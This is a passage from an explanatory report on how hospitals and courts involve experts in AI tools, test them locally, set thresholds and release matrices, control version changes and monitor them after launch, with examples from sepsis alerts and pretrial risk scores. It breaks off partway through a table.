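A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two doctors who trained at the same hospital may make the same mistake. When a third doctor settles a dispute, the final label looks as certain as any other. Keeping each doctor's original label lets the team check later whether the tool does worse on cases where the doctors disagreed.

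### When there is no true answer

Suppose ten judges read the same bail file, and six would release the defendant while four would set cash bail. They may have understood the instructions differently or needed a fact that wasn't in the file, and the team can fix either problem. But they may also disagree about how much risk justifies detention, and another judge can't settle that by reading the file more carefully.

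If the team uses the majority's answer as the correct label, the tool will learn to recommend release in every such case. The view of 60% of the judges will become the court's standard advice, and the data will no longer show that the other 40% disagreed. A low kappa is useful evidence that the law leaves judges some discretion, but this approach would make it look like sloppy labelling.

A better option is for the court to have the tool show how the judges divided, or give no recommendation in cases of this kind. The court can also limit the tool to questions with a checkable answer, such as whether the defendant has missed a hearing before. If a higher court has settled a legal point, its ruling can serve as the correct answer for the courts below, at least until the law changes. Judges may also adopt a common policy, but they should announce it rather than hide it in training data.

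### Which errors are worse

Two versions of a sepsis alert can be equally good on paper but suit different hospitals, depending on how doctors weigh missed cases against false alarms. Suppose version A misses 10 cases a year and raises 300 false alarms, while version B misses 20 and raises 80. If doctors think one missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, A's errors are as bad as 500 false alarms (10 × 20 + 300) and B's are as bad as 480, so B is slightly better. If they think a missed case is as bad as 30 false alarms, the totals are 600 for A and 680 for B, so A is better.

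The data can't show whether 20 or 30 is right, so doctors and nurses should discuss it, preferably with patients, before they see which version a developer prefers. Chew and Ngiam recommend methods such as decision curve analysis, which compares the net benefit of acting on a tool's predictions. The hospital can choose its exact threshold later, but the developer needs to know roughly which errors matter so that it can build and test for them.

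Judges have less freedom to choose these weights because bail law may already favour release. A developer who treats an unnecessary detention and a new arrest as equally bad may therefore contradict the law without realising it.

### Questions, answers and forbidden outputs for text tools

Every tool needs limits. Clinicians might bar a sepsis alert from ordering drugs, and a court might forbid the use of its pretrial score in sentencing. Tools that generate text need longer lists of limits because they can produce almost anything.

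Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposes two sets of tests that experts can help write. One is a "golden set" of realistic questions with reference answers or required facts. The tool's answer can be worded differently from the reference answer, but it must include the required facts and not contradict them. The other set contains requests the tool should refuse or redirect, such as a request for a diagnosis in a program that only explains how to use software.

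The tests for a discharge-summary tool and a tool that makes timelines from court filings might look like this:

| Test | Discharge summary | Case timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Required facts | Penicillin allergy, new drug doses, follow-up date | Date and author of every filing |
| Trap | The record mentions a drug that the patient stopped taking years ago | One party withdrew a motion |
| Forbidden output | A diagnosis that no doctor made | An opinion on who should win |
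| Matched pair | The same record with a different ethnicity | The same filings with the parties' names changed |

Experts are especially useful for writing trap questions because they know which mistakes look plausible. They should also keep some questions secret from the developers, who might otherwise tune the tool to answer them.

Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change. Software can detect a missing date or an answer the tool should have refused to give, but experts still need to judge subtler answers. Zhou developed the approach partly from experience with a help assistant in clinical research software, and doesn't show that it prevents more errors than other methods. Even if a tool answers 100 randomly chosen questions without a failure, its true failure rate on similar questions could be about 3%.

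### EURAID and a German discharge-summary tool

*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital "In-House" Medical Device Development and Implementation* (2026) describes how a hospital could organise this work. Its framework, European Responsible AI Development (EURAID), came out of four workshops, a literature review and a four-month consensus process. The framework's six steps are bringing people together, agreeing on the tool's purpose, developing it, testing it, training staff, and then running, monitoring and eventually retiring the tool.

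Clinical experts identify what would be useful, and the team turns this into an "intended purpose" that names the clinical problem and the patients or staff the tool is for. Users comment on successive versions. Employee representatives look after staff interests in workload and job security. An "AI-System Owner" who understands both healthcare and AI leads the team and is accountable for the tool. Everyone should know from the start how much influence they have. EURAID warns against suggesting that everyone has an equal say in every decision, because people who find out that they don't may lose trust in the whole project.

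One example is a German project that built a tool to draft discharge summaries, so that hospital doctors would spend less time on paperwork. The tool suggests text based on data from the hospital's information system. The team developed the prototype in several rounds and validated it with real clinical data. The paper proposes a trial that would assign whole wards either to use the tool or to carry on as usual. It would compare how much time doctors spend on documentation and how independent reviewers rate the quality of the summaries.

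The project stopped at the development stage, so it can't show whether EURAID leads to better tools. The listed participants were managers, developers, the system owner, IT specialists, clinical experts and users. Employee representatives and quality managers, who are important under EURAID, aren't on the list, although one person can fill several roles. According to the paper, small hospitals would find it even harder to assemble the full team.

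### How experts lost ground in one chatbot project

Frameworks describe how experts should take part, but a busy team may not work that way. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) describe the 12 weeks one of them spent inside a team building a chatbot to advise university teachers. The experts were teaching consultants, not doctors or judges, but they also had confidential clients and skills that were hard to write down.

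The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but gave up because recording might have discouraged people from speaking freely. They staged conversations instead, but these were too few and took too long to clean up. Next they built a simulated teacher that asked questions, and paid 18 experts by the hour to answer them. This produced more than 130 dialogues, though the experts found the work repetitive.

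That still wasn't enough to train the model, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues that imitated the experts' answers. Nobody had time to evaluate these dialogues directly before training. Experts helped write the criteria for judging the chatbot in three 90-minute workshops, with two experts in each. Some were confused about whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. They couldn't immediately see how a change in wording affected the scores, and made mostly minor edits.

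The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, but they found this too tedious. Developers and another language model took over the rating, though the model's scores were sometimes inconsistent. Each decision had a sensible reason, but the experts ended up with much less influence over the chatbot than originally planned. The study covers one team and ends before the chatbot's launch, so it doesn't show whether the experts' reduced influence made the advice worse.

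Some experts worried about how the project would use their knowledge. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" even though it was trying to take their job. Most doubted that a chatbot could replace them, partly because their clients needed confidentiality and trust. They were willing to help because they trusted their university. They said they would have been less comfortable helping a company.

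Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their work will be used for training, testing or deployment. They also suggest signing agreements that limit later uses of the work and giving experts regular chances to review synthetic examples. A hospital should settle these points before it asks doctors to write model discharge summaries, especially if a supplier could reuse the summaries in a product for other hospitals. Judges have an extra reason for caution, because a company could use their explanations to build a tool that predicts their rulings and sell the predictions to litigants.

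### Token involvement and how to detect it

Detailed accounts of judges or court staff shaping a tool at this stage seem to be rare. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* reanalyses a risk tool that used data from the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, a state body whose members include judges. But a body can supply data without choosing the outcome the tool predicts, and courts more often contribute later, when they write the table of recommendations. A developer's claim that it "worked with judges" does not show what those judges decided.

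Experts often have only token involvement when they join after someone else has set the target. They may then spend a meeting discussing the colour of the alert or the layout of the printout. Szymanski and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people invited into AI projects commonly comment on the interface but lack the preparation to assess the model. Experts can also start with real influence and lose it, as the teaching consultants did.

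Chiodo and colleagues' test for a real consultation, whether a different answer could have led to a different result, also applies here. To apply it, the team can keep a log of each decision, with its date, what the experts advised, what changed and the reasons for rejecting any advice. Suppose doctors make 40 suggestions about a sepsis alert and the developer accepts 30. If all 30 concern wording and layout, and the 10 rejected ones concern the definition of sepsis, the doctors have had no say in what the alert predicts, even though the developer accepted most of their suggestions.

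A team may have good reason to reject advice, because experts can be wrong or ask for data that doesn't exist. It is more worrying if nobody can explain the rejection. Someone outside the team can also interview the experts separately and ask what the tool predicts, which errors they chose to tolerate and what would have made them stop the project. If they can't answer, the tool's documentation shouldn't name them as evidence that doctors or judges designed it.

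## Implementation: local testing and configuration

Hospitals and courts that buy a finished tool can still test it on their own cases, choose its settings and refuse to launch it. Local testing matters because the same software can perform very differently from one hospital to the next, as a widely used American sepsis alert did.

### Six steps from purchase to launch

The professional lead should write down the reasons to stop before seeing any results, since it is tempting to lower the bar for a tool the hospital has already paid for. A reasonable order is:

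| Step | What the professional lead decides | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's evidence | Whether the developer tested the right outcome on similar people | The developer won't explain how it defined the outcome |
| Test on past local cases | Which definition to use, and which groups to check separately | Poor results for an important group, or too few cases to tell |
| Run a silent deployment | How long it lasts, and what results are good enough | Scores arrive too late, or are much less accurate than on past cases |
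| Set the configuration | The threshold, and what staff do after an alert | Every setting misses too many cases or overwhelms the staff |
| Pilot | Where to try the tool, and what to measure | Staff ignore the alerts, or patients come to harm |
| Decide on launch | Whether to hold it up | Users haven't had their training, or nobody has time to monitor the tool |

Stopping doesn't have to mean abandoning the tool. The hospital can recalibrate it, use it on different patients or test it for longer.

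### The Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan

Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. By these figures, only about 12% of the hospitalisations with an alert involved sepsis.

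The researchers also calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would have an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1. The Epic model's was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

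The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, which can reveal that a doctor already suspects sepsis. When University of Michigan researchers later tested it using only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, it did no better than chance, according to *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*.

A lead who reads a developer's report should ask how the developer defined the outcome, whether the predictions came before doctors acted, and which hospitals took part. The original Epic sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

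### What the second version changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had retrained it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original version. The new version did better at every site and every threshold.

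The 2021 results are therefore a poor guide to the current version, but they still matter to hospitals that use the original. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using it and 95 had moved to the second version.

The four health systems also got quite different results from the second version. For comparison, the researchers found the score at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

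| Health system | Score needed | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Other patients who set off an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 17% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 12% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 6% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 4% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach hospital than sepsis that begins during their stay. The model also did worse in the two systems that contained only large specialist hospitals.

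Even the 60% figure overstates the share of sepsis cases the model catches. The model isn't reliable during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching only about 42% of all cases. A hospital would want to know this before relying on the alert in its emergency department.

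### Testing on past cases

A hospital can start by testing the tool on its own past records, at no risk to patients. The data team replays old admissions, gives the tool only the information staff had at each moment, and compares its scores with the diagnoses. If a nurse took blood at 10 a.m. but the result reached the record at noon, the tool must not receive the result until noon in the replay.

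The test needs enough cases of sepsis. If the tool catches 60 of 100 cases, the true figure is probably between 50% and 70%. If it catches 15 of 25, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, a range too wide to help much in deciding whether to buy the tool. A hospital with four cases a month would need about two years of records to reach 100.

A court can test a risk score on old cases by calculating each person's score and checking whether they missed a hearing or were arrested again, but only for people it released. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps American courts use the Public Safety Assessment, recommends testing the score locally before use and again every few years. If a court can't test it beforehand, APPR (2022) advises testing it after a year of use.

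By then an untested score could have influenced thousands of hearings. A court without usable records could instead have staff calculate the scores for a year without showing them to the judges. Dane County did something similar in its trial of the score, where judges didn't see it in half the cases.

### Silent deployment

In a silent deployment, the tool runs on live cases but the people making decisions don't see its output. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) recommend using silent deployment to compare predictions with outcomes, check different groups of patients and estimate how many alerts staff would receive. It can also reveal faults that old records may not show, such as laboratory results that reach the tool an hour late.

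Hospitals can measure a sepsis alert's accuracy more reliably before launch than after it. Once doctors see the alerts, they may order more blood cultures and antibiotics, and researchers often use those orders to decide who had sepsis. The alert can then seem more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected their study, which took place after launch. The four health systems in the study already relied on the original alert, so they couldn't switch off all the alerts for a silent test.

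Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine hospitals, silently tested the second version of a sepsis prediction model. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, analysed 198,494 visits over nearly six months. At a score of 9, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases but flagged 21.2% of all visits. Staff would have had to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis.

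These figures use the definition of sepsis on which the hospitals had trained the model. Under that definition, 5,832 visits involved sepsis, compared with 2,366 under the definition used for American hospital quality reports and 3,881 under one designed for public health surveillance. Depending on the definition, 5.9% to 11.4% of alerts were right. A lead who chose the definition after seeing these results could make the alert look almost twice as accurate.

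A silent deployment can't show whether patients would do better with the tool, because nobody acts on its predictions. If the tool works, patients also go without its warnings during that time. The lead should therefore set an end date at the start.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, of whom 600 have sepsis, and two possible alert thresholds remain after the silent deployment. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who set off the alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't.

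| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 80% | 92% |
| Sepsis cases found | 480 | 360 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 120 | 240 |
| False alerts | 1,880 | 752 |
| Total alerts | 2,360 | 1,112 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 20% | 32% |

The lower threshold finds 120 more cases but produces 1,248 more alerts, of which 1,128 are false. That is about nine extra false alerts for each extra case. If staff spend 15 minutes on each alert, the extra alerts take 312 hours a year, or 2.6 hours per extra case.

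Whether this is worthwhile depends on how it affects patients. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. But a false alert takes a nurse away from other patients and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, or to fluids that are dangerous for someone with heart failure.

Clinicians also know things that are not in the table, such as whether doctors are already treating some of the 120 extra patients when the alert goes off. If doctors have already recognised 80 of them, the lower threshold helps only 40, with about 31 extra alerts for each patient helped.

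Staff may also respond to a smaller share of alerts when there are more of them. Suppose nurses respond promptly to 95% of alerts at the higher threshold, but only 70% at the lower one. They would act on 342 cases of sepsis with the higher threshold and 336 with the lower, so the more sensitive setting would help slightly fewer patients.

Analysts sometimes choose a threshold by formula. Youden's index, for example, selects the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which here is the lower one. The index gives equal weight to a percentage point of each, but in this hospital a point of sensitivity is 6 patients and a point of specificity is 94. It therefore treats a missed case as about 16 times as bad as a false alert. The doctors and nurses might agree with that weighting, but an analyst shouldn't decide it for them by picking a formula.

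One threshold may not suit the whole hospital. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was a score of 9 for all visits but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department.

### Muting repeated alerts

The Epic model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can set off many alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), evaluates the second version, which ran silently in three hospitals near Boston. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation, the researchers found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospitalisation once, and 24 when they assessed predictions throughout each stay. The larger number is probably closer to what a nurse would experience.

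Hospitals can mute further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend such measures because muting for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts in their simulation. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts were silencing later correct ones. Their hospitals hadn't retrained the model, so a retrained version might do better.

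The results are compatible, since muting can reduce the number of alerts and also remove some useful ones. The harm depends on how the nurse responds to the first alert. A muted second alert matters less if she puts the patient on a watchlist and checks him every two hours. If she dismisses the first alert, there may be no further alert about him until the eight hours are up. The lead should choose the muting rule and the response together, and test the rule during the silent deployment.

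### The pilot and the decision to launch

In a pilot, staff on one or two wards see the alerts and act on them. The hospital can measure how quickly they respond and how often they dismiss alerts, and check whether the night shift can cope. It can also switch the alerts off for an hour to test the fallback.

A pilot is usually too small to show whether the alert saves lives. If the ward treats 60 patients with sepsis and nine would normally die, a fall to seven could easily be due to chance. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomisation where possible. Otherwise, a hospital could introduce the alert on different wards at different times and compare the results.

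A simple comparison of deaths before and after a tool's launch can mislead. Dutta and colleagues describe a study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the Epic model was introduced. They warn that staff may have begun to notice milder cases, which would lower the death rate among sepsis patients even if the alert saved nobody.

If the hospital goes ahead, it should record exactly what it is launching. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an evidence summary from the Australian state of New South Wales, includes a proposal for a register of AI tools that would list each tool's version, launch date, responsible people, authorised users and local test results. NSW Health cautions that many of the measures in its summary are untested in real health systems, but a register is inexpensive and helps the hospital keep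 track of who approved what.

### The matrix that turns scores into release conditions

The court's counterpart to an alert threshold is its release-conditions matrix, a table of recommendations. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* divides the matrix into a grid that gives the release level for each pair of scores and a table that lists the conditions for each level. The lowest level might involve only court-date reminders, while higher levels might add monthly check-ins or a curfew.

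APPR wants courts to leave detention out of the matrix, because it believes a judge should consult the matrix only after deciding to release someone. It also opposes including money bail, but its *Responsible Use of the PSA* reports that many sites include it, and Dane County's recommendations included cash bail. A sample matrix from the Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, goes further and presumes detention for violent felony charges.

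A court new to the Public Safety Assessment has to write its first matrix partly by guesswork. About 90% of people with the lowest scores succeeded on release in the places where researchers developed and tested the tool, but the court doesn't yet know its local rate. APPR therefore asks courts to analyse local results and adjust the matrix.

The scores also leave out things that matter, so someone with no criminal record who is charged with a very serious violent offence may score low and be placed on the lowest level of the matrix. Many places add a rule for such charges, but APPR advises keeping exceptions few so that the matrix still applies in most cases.

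### Who sets the matrix

In APPR's model, a local policy team writes the matrix. The team usually includes judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, court administrators, police, and staff from the jail, pretrial services and victim services.

Local documents show how judges and pretrial agencies share responsibility. In Nevada and Sierra counties in California, which use a different risk score, both judges and pretrial services officers use the matrix to choose conditions, according to California Courts (2024). In Davis County, Utah, the scores determine whether a defendant checks in by automated phone call or in person, but the pretrial agency decides how often to test urine for drugs, according to a Utah Courts document. Judges who approve the Davis County matrix therefore leave part of the configuration to the agency.

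Such a team knows more than judges alone about what supervision is available. But prosecutors and defence lawyers represent opposing sides in the cases the matrix affects, so a panel of judges should still approve the team's draft. The judges may also need preparation. In APPR's *Guide to the Pretrial Decision Framework*, someone involved in North Carolina's reforms recalls that many participants, including a lot of judges, didn't fully know the state's pretrial release laws.

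The team should also set a date for reviewing the matrix. Utah's pretrial release committee put an annual review of the Public Safety Assessment on its October 2021 agenda, along with a published case against such tools. The same agenda included a comparison of another matrix, on defendants' ability to pay, "as-designed vs. as-used" (Utah Courts, 2021). That comparison is worth copying, because judges may not be using a matrix as intended.

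### Moving one score to supervision

Suppose 300 defendants share a score, and 30% would miss court if they received only reminders. Moving all 300 from reminders to supervision might help some of the 90 who would miss court, but it would also burden the 210 who would have appeared anyway. If supervision means a monthly check-in for six months, those 210 people would make 1,260 unnecessary check-ins. Each could cost someone a morning's pay, and missing one could put a defendant back in front of the judge.

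If supervision prevented a third of the missed hearings, the court would supervise ten people to prevent one missed hearing. Supervision may prevent fewer than that. APPR cites two studies in which supervision helped people at moderate or higher risk appear in court, and two in which low-risk people did no better or did worse with supervision. The evidence that reminders improve attendance is stronger.

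As with the sepsis alert, an analyst can count the people affected but can't say how many unnecessary check-ins are justified to prevent one missed hearing. Missed hearings delay justice for victims and waste witnesses' time, while supervision restricts people who haven't been convicted. APPR's principle is to use the least restrictive conditions that reasonably assure attendance. A panel of judges would have to explain why reminders weren't enough for people with this score before moving all of them to supervision.

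### Configuring a text tool

Text tools have no single threshold. Their configuration is mostly written instructions and lists of documents, so a small edit by one person can affect every later draft. Truhn and Kather (2026), in *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice*, expect hospitals to replace unofficial use of public chatbots with private tools that search approved material and cite it. The settings for a hospital and a court might look like this:

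| Setting | Discharge summaries | Legal research and case timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Draft a summary for the doctor to edit | Find authorities and list events, but don't propose a ruling |
| Approved sources | The patient's record and the hospital's drug guide | The court file and a licensed legal database |
| Prompt | "List drugs stopped as well as drugs started" | "Include withdrawn motions and mark them as withdrawn" |
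| Required citation | A link from each dose to its entry in the record | A link from each quotation to the page it came from |
| Missing information | Leave a gap and say what is missing | Say that the search found no authority |

The doctor or judge acting as professional lead should approve these settings, because they involve professional judgement. A prompt that limits discharge summaries to 150 words, for example, may cause the tool to leave out a penicillin allergy. A court prompt that asks for "the strongest arguments" could favour whichever side wrote more clearly.

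Approved sources reduce invented content but don't eliminate it. Truhn and Kather warn that a tool may still credit a sentence to the wrong document, make claims the source doesn't support or confuse drugs with similar names. They suggest showing the relevant passages before the tool's conclusion. Links to the sources would have helped anyone who opened them catch the invented quotations in the two withdrawn American rulings.

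Silent deployment also works for text tools. The tool drafts summaries that nobody on the ward sees, and reviewers compare them with the ones doctors signed. Reviewers shouldn't assume the doctor was right when the two differ. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI extracted hospital quality measures from records, and nearly half of its disagreements with human staff were due to human error. If the drafts aren't good enough, the hospital can change the prompt, the model or the sources, or permit fewer uses.

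### Controlling version changes

The supplier of a text tool may replace its underlying model after a hospital has tested it. Truhn and Kather argue that version changes must never be silent. They compare the process to managing a hospital's list of approved drugs, with tests before each change and a record of who approved it. Their advice concerns cancer care, but courts could use the same process.

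Before accepting a new version, the hospital can rerun its fixed set of test cases and compare the results one by one. Suppose the old and new versions of a discharge-summary tool each make five mistakes in 100 cases. The old version writes five clumsy sentences, while the new one leaves out three allergies and two changes of dose. The lead should reject the new version, even though comparing only the totals would show no difference.

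Prompts and source lists need the same care. For each change, the hospital should record the date, the reason, the test results and the person who approved it, and keep the old version so that staff can return to it. Truhn and Kather also want each piece of text that a tool adds to a patient's record to be labeled with the question asked, the sources consulted and the model version. If doctors discover in June that the April version confused two drugs, they can use the labels to find the affected summaries without rereading a year of them.

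A hospital or court can ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes and keep the old version running during tests. A judge with an ordinary chatbot account has no such control because the company can change the model without warning. She can occasionally rerun a few test questions, but it is safer to use the chatbot only for work that she or a clerk will check against the original documents.

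## Monitoring: checking quality after launch

A tool that did well in local tests can get worse after launch, even if nobody changes the software. The hospital may start treating older patients, the laboratory may replace a machine, or a new bail law may change who is released before trial. Individual users can't easily notice this drift. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge from them whether the scores are right across a population.

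Even a serious fault can go unnoticed. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a computer scientist recalls working in the IT department of a medical institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. A sepsis alert that relied on those results could have been wrong for just as long.

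### What to measure and what each measure can hide

No single figure shows whether a tool still works, because each one can look healthy while something else goes wrong:

| Measure | What it means | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the tool is right | If 6% of patients have sepsis, an alert that never goes off is right for 94% of patients |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match what happens: of 100 patients given a 20% risk, about 20 should develop sepsis | Two groups with true risks of 10% and 30% can average 20% |
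| Results by group | The same figures for each sex, ethnic group, age band or ward | Real differences, if a group has too few cases to reveal them |
| Override rate | The share of outputs that users reject | Whether the users were right |
| Missing data | The share of inputs that are absent or late | Inputs that arrive on time but are wrong |
| Number of alerts | How often the tool interrupts staff | A rise in false alerts that offsets a fall in correct ones |
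| Complaints and reports | Problems that staff, patients or defendants raise | Problems that nobody recognises |

Measuring the accuracy of a sepsis alert requires at least two figures: the share of sepsis cases it catches and the share of its alerts that are correct.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group. Suppose an alert catches 480 of 600 sepsis cases a year, or 80%. If 60 of the cases are in one ethnic group and the alert catches only 30 of them, the rate is 50% for that group and 83% for everyone else. Because the group has only about five cases a month, the data team would need several months of records to rule out chance.

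Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If nurses dismiss only 2% of alerts, the alerts may be very good, or the nurses may have stopped thinking about them. Poursoltan and colleagues make the same point about doctors who barely edit an AI draft. To tell the difference, someone has to check a random sample of the outputs that users accepted. If 1 in 100 was wrong, the users' trust seems reasonable, but if 15 were wrong, they probably aren't checking.

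Keeping the right records makes monitoring much easier. For software that reads prostate biopsies, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* recommends storing the model version, the software's output, the pathologist's final diagnosis, whether the pathologist changed it after seeing the output, and the reason for accepting or rejecting the suggestion. Letting pathologists pick that reason from a short list would be less likely to discourage overrides than requiring a written explanation.

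Some outcomes take a long time to learn. A hospital usually knows within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a court may wait a year for a case to end. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests checking an earlier outcome as a warning, such as five-day survival for a tool that predicts 30-day survival. *TRIAGE* recommends watching for shifts in the inputs and in the spread of predicted risks. These signs appear quickly, but *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cautions that they may miss drift that matters to patients, so they can't replace a later check against outcomes.

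### A routine with triggers

One of the informaticians interviewed for the "responsibility vacuum" study wanted something like a car's service manual, with a check of drift and performance every three months. Regulators haven't written one. According to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models*, American and European authorities stress monitoring but don't specify how to detect a decline in performance. A hospital or court could start with a schedule like this:

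| How often | Sepsis alert | Pretrial risk score | Who reads the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | Number of alerts, late or missing laboratory results | Missing scores, gaps in criminal records | Data team or court analyst |
| Monthly | Sepsis cases caught, alerts that were right, overrides, staff reports | Departures from the recommendations, complaints | Professional lead |
| Twice a year | Results by group and ward, audit of random charts | Recalculation of a random sample of scores | Professional lead and analyst |
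| Yearly | Patient outcomes, staff time, whether to keep the alert | Outcomes for released defendants, by score and group | Medical director, or panel of judges |
| After any change | Fixed test cases, then closer checks for a month | Effect of a new law or new table of recommendations | Professional lead |

Reading the figures achieves little if nobody has agreed what would count as bad. *Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* advises hospitals to name two or three conditions in advance that automatically prompt a review, and to give a standing group the job of responding. The figures below are only examples:

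| Response | Sepsis alert | Pretrial risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | It catches 34 or fewer of a month's 50 sepsis cases, or the number of alerts rises by half in a week | People who score 4 miss court as often as people who score 5, or more than 2% of sampled scores contain a mistake |
| Suspend | Laboratory results stop reaching it, or it contributes to serious harm that could happen again tomorrow | A software fault changes the scores, or the law no longer allows one of the nine facts |
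| Retire | It still misses too many cases after recalibration, or nobody is left to maintain it | Even with new weights, it can't separate people who return to court from people who don't |

### Telling a worse alert from a bad month

The trigger of 34 cases comes from a calculation. If the alert normally catches 80% of sepsis cases, it will catch about 40 out of 50 in a typical month, but luck alone will sometimes produce 36 or 44. The lead has to choose how low the number can go before somebody investigates. Suppose the alert's true rate falls to 65%:

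| Investigate if the alert catches | False alarms while it still catches 80% | Chance of noticing the fall in its first month |
|---|---|---|
| 34 or fewer of 50 | About one every three years | 72% |
| 31 or fewer of 50 | About one every 33 years | 38% |

The first trigger seems better for sepsis, since finding a real problem sooner is worth an unnecessary investigation every three years. A control chart uses the same idea. It plots a figure over time, with limits that show when a change is too large to attribute to chance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that many of these methods come from manufacturing, where data are much more uniform than in medicine. For example, a hospital whose sepsis cases double every winter may need different limits for those months.

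### How many outputs to audit

Staff can find some errors only by checking a sample of outputs against the original records. The sample has to be random, because staff tend to remember the strangest cases, and large enough to reveal these errors.

Suppose 2% of a tool's outputs are wrong. The chance that a random sample contains no errors is 0.98 multiplied by itself once for each output in the sample:

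- for 50 outputs, 0.98^50 = 0.36
- for 150 outputs, 0.98^150 = 0.05

An audit of 50 cases would therefore find no mistakes 36% of the time, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that the tool makes none. An audit of 150 cases would miss them all only about 5% of the time. At ten minutes a case, the larger audit would take 25 hours, which is a lot for a doctor who also sees patients.

A tool may still make errors even if an audit finds none. If a random sample contains no errors, the upper limit on the tool's error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the sample size. For a sample of 300 outputs, the limit is about 1%. Checking those 300 would take 50 hours.

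These figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, a true error rate of 2% looks like 1.2%, and a sample of 150 cases will show no errors about 16% of the time. The hospital would need about 250 cases to bring that chance back down to 5%. Having two people check some of the same cases gives a rough estimate of how many errors each one misses.

A random sample is also an inefficient way to find sepsis cases that the alert missed. In the earlier example of a hospital with 10,000 patients a year, the lower threshold left 7,640 patients without an alert, and 120 of them had sepsis. A random sample of 150 of their charts would contain only two or three of those cases. It is quicker to check which patients diagnosed with sepsis never set off an alert. That won't find patients whose sepsis the doctors missed too, so the team should still read some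 randomly chosen charts.

### When a successful alert looks wrong

Alerts are hard to check because they are supposed to change what doctors do. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When doctors see a high score, they give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the records show a prediction that didn't come true.

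Suppose 1,000 patients stay on a ward and the alert flags 100 of them. Without extra treatment, 40 of the flagged patients would go into septic shock, along with 10 of the other 900. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of their 40 cases:

| | Without early treatment | With early treatment |
|---|---|---|
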